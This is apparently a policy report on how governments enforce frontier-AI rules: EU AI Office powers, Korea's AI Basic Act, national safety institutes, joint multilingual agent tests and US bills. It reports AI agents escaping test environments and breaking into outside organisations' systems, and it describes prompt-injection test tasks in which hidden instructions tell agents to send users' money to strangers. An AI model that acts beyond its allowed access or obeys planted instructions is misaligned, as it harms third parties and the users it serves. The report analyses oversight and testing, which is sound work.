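A company that adapts someone else's model is usually exempt from most of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes responsible for the new version only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Many of the national models that governments build from open-weight ones would use far less.

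Developers also generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm. The leading models of late 2026 are newer, so their developers must comply now.

The Act lets a developer release a model without waiting for the Office's approval. The developer tests the model itself and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Office can challenge that decision.

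### The Code of Practice

Much of the Act is too general for an engineer to follow. A duty to "assess and mitigate" a risk, for example, could mean a week of testing or a year. Independent experts therefore drew up a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they should write down how they will judge risks, send the Office a report on each new model and, in many cases, let qualified outsiders test the model. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer should send a first report within five days.

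Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, and that other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

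This is a sensible arrangement for a small regulator, because it can check many companies against one document. The danger is that the regulator might accept a company's signature in place of scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in summer 2026.

### From dialogue to withdrawal

The Office prefers to begin with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff ask a developer how it finds and reduces risks, and the developer answers voluntarily. Dialogue was the only tool available in the first year the duties applied. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls it the "first tool of choice" and expects it to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that the Office has stronger tools.

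If talks with a company are not enough, the Commission can send it a formal request under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act already requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and that the company risks a fine if it still does not reply.

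Documents contain only what a developer has measured and written down. Article 92 lets the Office run its own tests on the model if the documents leave doubt about compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then demand access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to run the tests.

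Article 92 seems broad enough to cover access to a model's parameters and to a version without safeguards, the kinds of access that AISI has found most revealing, but it mentions neither. A developer might go to court before handing over its most valuable secret, so the first demand for such access could take a long time to settle.

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a company to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also ends use by existing customers. The developer of a closed model could do either by switching off access for European users, but neither order would affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

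Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Office therefore needs staff or outside experts who can test models before it can use this power, one of its most useful.

A company can avoid an order by promising to change its behaviour. After the incidents in the summer, for example, a developer could promise to cut off internet access during hacking tests and to monitor every run. If the Commission found this sufficient, it could make the promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. A binding promise can fix the problem sooner than a fine. But it has to be specific enough to check, and checking it also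 requires technical staff.

### The size of a fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is half the turnover of a start-up that earns €30 million a year. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably fine such a start-up far less than the maximum.

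Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to answer a request or refuse access to a model. Article 101 instead applies the same maximum to a developer that breaks its duties, withholds or falsifies information, denies access, or ignores a measure the Commission has required. Wilson Sonsini's summary of the powers also gives only the higher maximum. The lower figures resemble those in Article 99, which covers companies that give misleading information to national authorities.

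A company can be fined as much for withholding evidence as for the breach itself. If the maximum fine for withholding evidence were only a third as large, a company that had committed a serious breach could reduce its possible fine by refusing to hand over the evidence.

The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence. It must also take into account any promises the company made under the Code. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

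### Who does the testing?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for the unit in late July. People may have left in between, or the two sources may count temporary staff differently. On either count, the unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff.

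Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit. The whole Office has 140 people, but many of them do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry. To reach 160 by the end of 2030, the Commission would have to add nearly 30 specialists a year and replace those who left, while competing with AI companies for the same people.

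The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and no more than three come from any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel advises on how to classify and test models, and can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to an Article 92 evaluation.

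The panel's sixty experts outnumber the Office's own safety staff, but they have other jobs and cannot replace a permanent testing team. Their independence is also a concern, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned to do so with the developers' cooperation. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn, for example, leads Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of much of its practical experience. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* instead publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see where a conflict might arise.

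Contractors are the third source of testers. In 2025 the Commission offered €9.08 million for technical help, roughly what AISI spends in seven weeks. The work was divided into six lots. Five covered different kinds of risk, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. Virkkunen's reply to Parliament did not include a budget for the safety unit, so the total budget for testing is unclear.

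Contracts let the Office buy skills it cannot recruit quickly, but its own staff still need enough expertise to recognise a poor test. The Office held a workshop on what qualifications outside evaluators should have and how to keep them independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Christoph warns that very few people are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Commission, AISI and the developers may all be trying to hire the same firms.

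### What the Digital Omnibus added

EU lawmakers gave the AI Office more to do while its safety unit was still small. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The part on AI became law in 2026 and made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

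The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. If a Dutch start-up builds a customer-service chatbot on the same model, a Dutch authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. This division keeps 27 countries from investigating ChatGPT separately. It also leaves the Office with many everyday complaints that have little to do with frontier risks, for example that a chatbot failed to tell users they were talking to a machine.

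The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office has to enforce that ban against the chatbots it supervises.

National authorities may not be ready to take on their share of enforcement. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The deadline was August 2025. Weak national enforcement could leave products built on AI models largely unsupervised, even though the Office would keep its powers over the models themselves.

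### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, just over three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stopped people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside testers, whether they acted on outsiders' advice, and how they watched for misuse after release.

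The Office did not send the security questions to every leading developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions.

A second inquiry concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post about OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification arrived after the blog post, or if the Office did not pass it on to Parliament.

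On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The warning was unusually direct, but the Commission had not yet tested any of the models under Article 92. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October.

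By 14 October the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission confirmed the requests in November. It had asked about every case in which a model broke out of its test environment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Members of the scientific panel contributed some of the questions (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

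Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had also got into the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission named only OpenAI and Anthropic in its November statement. It may have been satisfied with what Google told it informally, or it may not have reached that case yet.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a required measure, a binding commitment or a fine involving any developer of a general-purpose model.

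### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen has insisted the existing rules are good enough to deal with rogue AI agents. Some lawyers disagree, because both incidents happened during testing and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. On a strict reading, a developer's duties would begin only when it released the model, and ordinary computer-crime law would cover any earlier escape from a laboratory.

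The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the Act applied only after release. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

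Article 2 also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". This may help the Commission less than it seems to, because the phrase was written with planned trials in mind, such as trying out a medical AI system in a hospital. OpenAI and Anthropic had not planned to test their models on other organisations.

The outcome may depend on which models were involved. If a model was already on sale in the EU, its developer had a continuing duty to manage its risks, and the exemption for work before release would be a weak defence. The rules would be harder to apply to an unreleased prototype. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to specify which model versions are available in the EU. The Commission would also have to connect the risk to Europe. Hugging Face is based in New York but has an office in Paris, which may be why the AI Office asked whether the incidents had affected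 the EU.

If the lawyers are right, the Office's powers have a serious gap. Developers test their most capable models with safeguards off before release, when an escaped model can do the most damage. The Office could still demand changes once the model was on the market, but that would be too late for people an escaped model had already attacked. The Commission might need a court ruling or a change to the Act to be sure of its legal position.

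### Are the powers too large for the Office?

Christoph considers the Office badly under-resourced for its duties. He contrasts it with the Commission team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. That team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases, yet the Commission took two years to fine the social network X, from opening proceedings in December 2023 to issuing the fine in December 2025. An AI case that began in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would end in late 2028, when the models that escaped in 2026 would probably be obsolete.

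The staff shortage matters less for the current inquiry than for an evaluation under Article 92, which might follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have already admitted that their models attacked outsiders. The Office needs to judge whether the companies took reasonable precautions, which a few dozen specialists can do from documents and interviews. An evaluation would be much harder because good tests take so long to build. If the Office cannot build or buy tests as good as AISI's, it will struggle to establish the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs before ordering a developer to reduce a systemic risk.

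The Office's defenders can reply that it rarely needs to use its powers, because developers cooperate better when they know it could. The copyright questions give this some support. More than 30 companies had failed to publish what the Act required or to answer informal questions during a year in which the Office could not punish them. This is good evidence that dialogue without compulsion did not work for those companies. The Commission has not reported how many have since complied, so the case does not yet show that compulsion works.

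The inquiry into the escaped agents offers better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some documents, then answered the Office's formal request for more. AISI could have asked the same questions but would have had to accept whatever the companies chose to give. But the companies were under heavy public pressure by then and might have answered AISI just as fully. Outsiders cannot see the replies, so they cannot tell whether the formal request produced anything new.

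The two sides are partly talking about different things. Legal power is enough to get a document that a company already has, but finding a danger that the company has missed, or does not want to find, takes people who can test the model. The threat behind the dialogue is also weaker for a developer that expects the Office never to run a serious test, because the developer can decide what to measure and so what its documents contain.

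More staff would help, but the Commission could make better use of its current staff by testing a few models properly instead of questioning every developer. It could choose one risk, such as hacking, hire contractors who already have tests for it, and demand a version of a leading model with its safeguards off. That demand would show how much access Article 92 gives in practice. The testing would also show how skilled the Office's staff are, since they would have to find something the developer had not already told them.

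## Other national institutes and their joint testing

South Korea, like the EU, has a law that lets officials investigate AI developers, but only six people at its AI safety institute test models. *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper 이데일리, compared that number with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. It also found that the Korean institute had far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts. The British figure is about twice DSIT's count of technical staff, so it may include other employees, but the gap with South Korea is large on either count.

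Most other national institutes are also small and have no such law to work with. Since 2024, many of them have shared some of their testing through an international network.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) calls South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law.

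South Korea's government opened its safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The Act later gave it a legal basis, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The institute is therefore harder to abolish than Britain's AISI, which a minister could close without a vote in Parliament. But the Ministry of Science and ICT holds the power to investigate and punish companies, and the institute can only give it technical evidence.

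The Act's safety duties require developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, manage incidents and send the results to the ministry. According to Baker Botts, an American law firm, the ministry's draft rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and add risk-based criteria. A separate part of the Act covers "high-impact" uses of AI, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules.

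South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the EU's. Grok 4 would exceed it by a factor of five, but the three teams in South Korea's model competition are far below it. If each team has 1,000 government-funded B200s, it would need more than three years of non-stop training to reach the threshold. The safety duties therefore fall mainly on foreign developers for now. That could change quickly, because the government's planned cluster of 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could reach the threshold in about a month.

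If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect the company and order it to stop or correct the violation. According to Cooley (2026), another law firm, the grounds for a fine include refusing an inspection, disobeying an order and failing to appoint a required local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000. The EU can fine even a small developer up to €15 million, more than 700 times as much. A large company could easily afford the Korean fine, so the ministry has to rely mostly on companies' reluctance to defy a government order in public.

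### A year without fines

The ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, it also put off most investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. The delay in investigations matters more for safety than the delay in fines, because officials who do not investigate cannot learn whether developers are doing the required work.

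According to ministry documents quoted in a critique published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the grace period is meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". This fairly describes enforcement, but the duties still apply, and the ministry rejected requests to suspend them (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Companies therefore have a reason to prepare during the grace period, though careless ones can wait.

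The grace period is due to end in January 2027. The newspaper Electronic Times reports that South Korea's main employers' federation has asked the government to extend it, arguing that companies cannot comply with detailed criteria that officials have not finished writing. Small firms and start-ups also complain that they are not ready. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for delaying fines but a weak one for delaying investigations, which would show officials where the rules are unclear.

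The ministry also has conflicting jobs. It buys GPUs, lends them to Korean developers and chooses the winners of the model competition, but it would also have to investigate those developers if one of their models passed the threshold. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 further favour promoting AI by requiring public bodies to consider AI products first when buying goods and services, 이데일리 reported. An institute with a legal foundation could provide some independence, but six evaluators are probably too few.

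### Six institutes that cannot compel developers

Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India and France all have public bodies for AI safety. None of these bodies can force a company to hand over a model.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body linked to the economy ministry. That September, the institute published guides on what to evaluate in an AI system and how to attack one during testing. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but includes no fines.

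Singapore's institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. It has helped lead all of the network's published joint tests, more than much larger countries have. It runs them on Moonshot, a free Singaporean testing toolkit similar in purpose to AISI's Inspect. Singapore mainly uses voluntary frameworks to govern general AI models.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within the federal department for innovation and industry. The institute does its own research and funds outside research, and it has analysed how well models behave in Farsi and Cantonese. A proposed Canadian AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

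Australia had already taken part in two joint tests when it announced its institute, within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in November 2025. For the first test, it used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A country with capable public laboratories can therefore build testing skills before it has an institute.

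India runs its institute through the IndiaAI Mission as a network of universities and other research organisations. The mission has funded work on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and removing unwanted knowledge from models. It set aside ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI over five years, which is about 0.2 per cent of its budget and equal to about ten days of AISI's spending.

France created INESIA, its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, in January 2025. It coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. The European AI Office, not INESIA, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models in France.

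Headcounts are incomplete, so the table also shows how many people received credit for the network's July 2025 test. The credit counts are estimates from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examines each member's role in the network's tests.

| Country | Announced funding | Staff | People credited, July 2025 | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
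| South Korea | — | 6 evaluators (2026) | 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | — | About 30 (2025) | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the parent centre (2022) | — | 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | — | 9 | 0 of 2 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million (2025) | — | 14 | 2 of 2 |
| India | ₹20.46 crore over five years (2024) | — | Not a member | Not a member |
| France | Uses its member bodies' resources | — | 6 | 1 of 2 |

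Canada's funding works out at about US$7 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget.

### China separates diplomacy from enforcement

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research bodies, as its counterpart to the safety institutes. The association was launched around the Paris summit in February 2025 and includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact but has no authority over Chinese developers.

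That authority belongs mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies have to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer.

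Chinese officials can therefore keep a product off the market until it passes, whereas the European AI Office can act only after release. But the Chinese tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, including political content that the government prohibits, so passing them is poor evidence about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Foreign institutes can test the hacking abilities of China's open-weight models themselves, as AISI and the American centre have done.

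Keeping the two roles apart lets Chinese scientists discuss dangerous abilities with foreigners without involving the censors. But the researchers who attend international meetings cannot promise that Chinese regulators will act on what they learn.

### The international network

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. France is a member itself and is also represented through the EU's AI Office. China and India are not in the network, although members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

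In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the work more accurately, because members mostly discuss how to run tests and interpret the results, not which models are safe enough to release.

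The network can publish guidance and organise joint tests, but it cannot give orders to companies or to its own members. Its first guidance document, completed around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, advises outside evaluators to decide what they want to learn before they choose a test. It also covers how to keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and record each run.

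Members don't all want the same things from the network. NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" there, and noted that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected much of the centre's own work. Members can agree fairly easily on technical matters such as how to keep logs, but they would find it much harder to decide whether an American model was too dangerous to sell.

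Adan and colleagues found three published joint tests up to October 2026.

| Published | Led by | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three existing tests, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking |
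| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Four unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |

The network had therefore published no new joint test for more than a year. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in 2026, but not as a network exercise.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise is the most useful of the three to examine because it dealt with AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that its main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models.

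Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The team assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public test sets. Kenya wrote ten new ones about scams such as phishing and impersonation. Members then translated everything into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They also gave the agents 132 simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send an email or transfer money without affecting anyone.

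Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as a false identity, and an agent passed only if it refused. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to accept the original request but not obey the hidden instruction. A third group contained traps. For example, if a user asked the agent to email a document to someone and the address book held two people with that name, a safe agent would ask which one the user meant.

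One closed model and one open-weight model attempted the tasks. Two other models judged the results, as did people who knew each language. Across nine languages and two agents, there were about 2,800 records to assess. Some were long, because markers had to follow the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer.

Both models performed poorly, with the closed model passing 46 per cent of tasks on average and the open-weight model 23 per cent. English had the highest overall pass rate, about 40 per cent, but it had no advantage for some kinds of task or for the open-weight model.

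These figures exaggerate the danger. In the tasks with traps, an agent also failed if it could not use its tools properly, even though this did no harm. Agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English because they could not carry them out. Faulty translations caused further failures, for instance when a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate for one model in one language also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the small differences between languages prove little.

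### Where the testers disagreed

The two AI judges often disagreed with the human markers, one in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while human markers failed it because it had started. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the human markers.

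This is the exercise's most important finding for governments, because an institute that relied on an AI judge to save staff time would get its least reliable results in the languages where it had the fewest people to check them. Human markers were not perfect either, and sometimes disagreed about whether a task was harmful. One disagreement was over whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

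France and South Korea also varied the test. French researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it no longer had to guess whether a request was malicious, since the testers already knew. South Korean researchers tried 11 settings for the randomness of a model's answers and found no significant effect on safety. They also found that larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones.

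Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models, using 119 tasks from two public collections. The choice of collection affected the success rate far more than the wording of the instructions or removing one tool. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no benefit. Higher limits did matter in AISI's later tests of newer models, so this result should not be treated as a permanent rule.

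### Do small institutes add anything?

The best evidence in favour of small institutes comes from multilingual testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that in the February 2025 exercise, safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful answer anyway. Refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a blunt refusal would seem rude. A tester who used literal translations and an English-speaking judge could easily misread such answers.

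Local knowledge of crime is also valuable. Kenya added tasks about scams that worried its own researchers to a test designed mostly elsewhere. But it contributed only ten of the 156 tasks, and Singapore ran them on its own platform.

Adan and colleagues see this as part of a wider problem. The institutes that led the joint tests also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya supplied tasks, translations and analysis, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. It therefore depended on others to find out how a model performed on tasks it had written. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

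Their evidence comes from published reports, which may omit work. They also defined independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so an institute that ran none was bound to score badly. Canada had no recorded model runs either, although it is much richer than Kenya. Either country may have chosen to concentrate on language work, but a government still needs a way to run future models if it wants to test them.

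Small institutes add much less when they study dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks. Governments do not each need their own version of AISI's cyber range, and an institute with six evaluators could not build a good one alongside tests for biology and loss of control. Some repetition is still useful, because a second team may find a mistake in the first team's work. Japan and Australia, for example, reran parts of the February 2025 test to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

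Joint testing also trains people. The AI Office has no recorded model runs in the February 2025 exercise, but five months later it was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. It gained that experience a year before it received the legal power to test companies' models.

Advice to national governments is harder to assess, since much of it is private. In a paper for the network on working with limited resources, INESIA suggests that evaluators first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. This is a good way for a small institute to avoid repeating foreign work. Ministers may need to know whether a chatbot for benefit claimants leaks personal data in the local language, but they may not need another general score for a new model.

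### Pool the institutes or keep them separate?

A shared institute could hire specialists whom most members cannot afford and build each expensive test once. It might also get better access to models, since a developer has little reason to give one small country early access but might find a single request from nine governments harder to refuse. The network has not yet shown that it can get such access. Its first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone could download, and nothing in the report on the third suggests that its models were unreleased.

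The arguments for national bodies are trust and control. An intelligence service may share secrets about an attack with its own government's testers but not with an office that reports to ten governments. Members of a joint office can also fall out, and Britain's loss of early access to American models in September 2026 shows the risk of relying on another government's tests.

It makes sense for countries to share the costly tests of hacking, biology and autonomy, and to keep small national teams for local languages, local crimes and advice to ministers. Each team should be able to run the shared tests itself, which takes some engineers and rented computing but not a budget as large as Britain's. Kenya could then try its scam tasks on every important new model without waiting for Singapore to organise another exercise.

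South Korea needs more than a small team, because its ministry may have to defend an order against a foreign developer in a Korean court. Officials could start from another institute's results, but they would need their own experts to repeat the test and answer the company's objections. Hiring those experts is more urgent than raising the maximum fine, since the ministry first has to show that a developer broke the law.

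## Proposals to give testing legal force

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals that would make testing a legal duty for developers of the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of leading models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on principles before he turns to a British AI bill. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This needs no law, but it depends on the companies' consent.

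### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Developers' duties under that version depended on their size and included risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The Foundation for American Innovation traces that clause to an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages, which critics had attacked for overriding the states.

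Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Targeted News Service reported that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and that Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three.

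| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | Continuing checks by verifiers with access inside the company | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| What stops a model | A government order against a dangerous model | Lack of approval | A government order against an unacceptably dangerous model |
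| Sanctions | Civil penalties | No lawful release without approval | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to outsiders |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give officials the power to block a release. If verifiers finished two months late, a developer would have to wait two months under the MONITOR Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could probably release its model on time unless officials found grounds to stop it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least put the requirement in a public law, whereas the administration has kept its framework secret.

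Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, partly because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission may lack power over such models, since the EU's AI Act exempts some work before release. However, a test may not count as deployment, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The American bill's sponsors would have to define "deployment" carefully to cover similar incidents.

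The draft would also give the American testing centre at NIST power over the pace of development. The centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on growth would be difficult to enforce because the measured rate depends on the test. AISI found that letting models process more text changed how fast they appeared to improve, so a developer could challenge almost any measurement in court.

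The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in the position of Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked in July, could then have a clearer claim for damages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint, argues that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It adds that turning this principle into a workable legal standard is the hardest part.

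The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate, the largest AI cluster would by then be about four times as powerful as when the bill passed.

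Passage by June is optimistic. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In his June 2026 order on testing, he expressly avoided creating a mandatory licence. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

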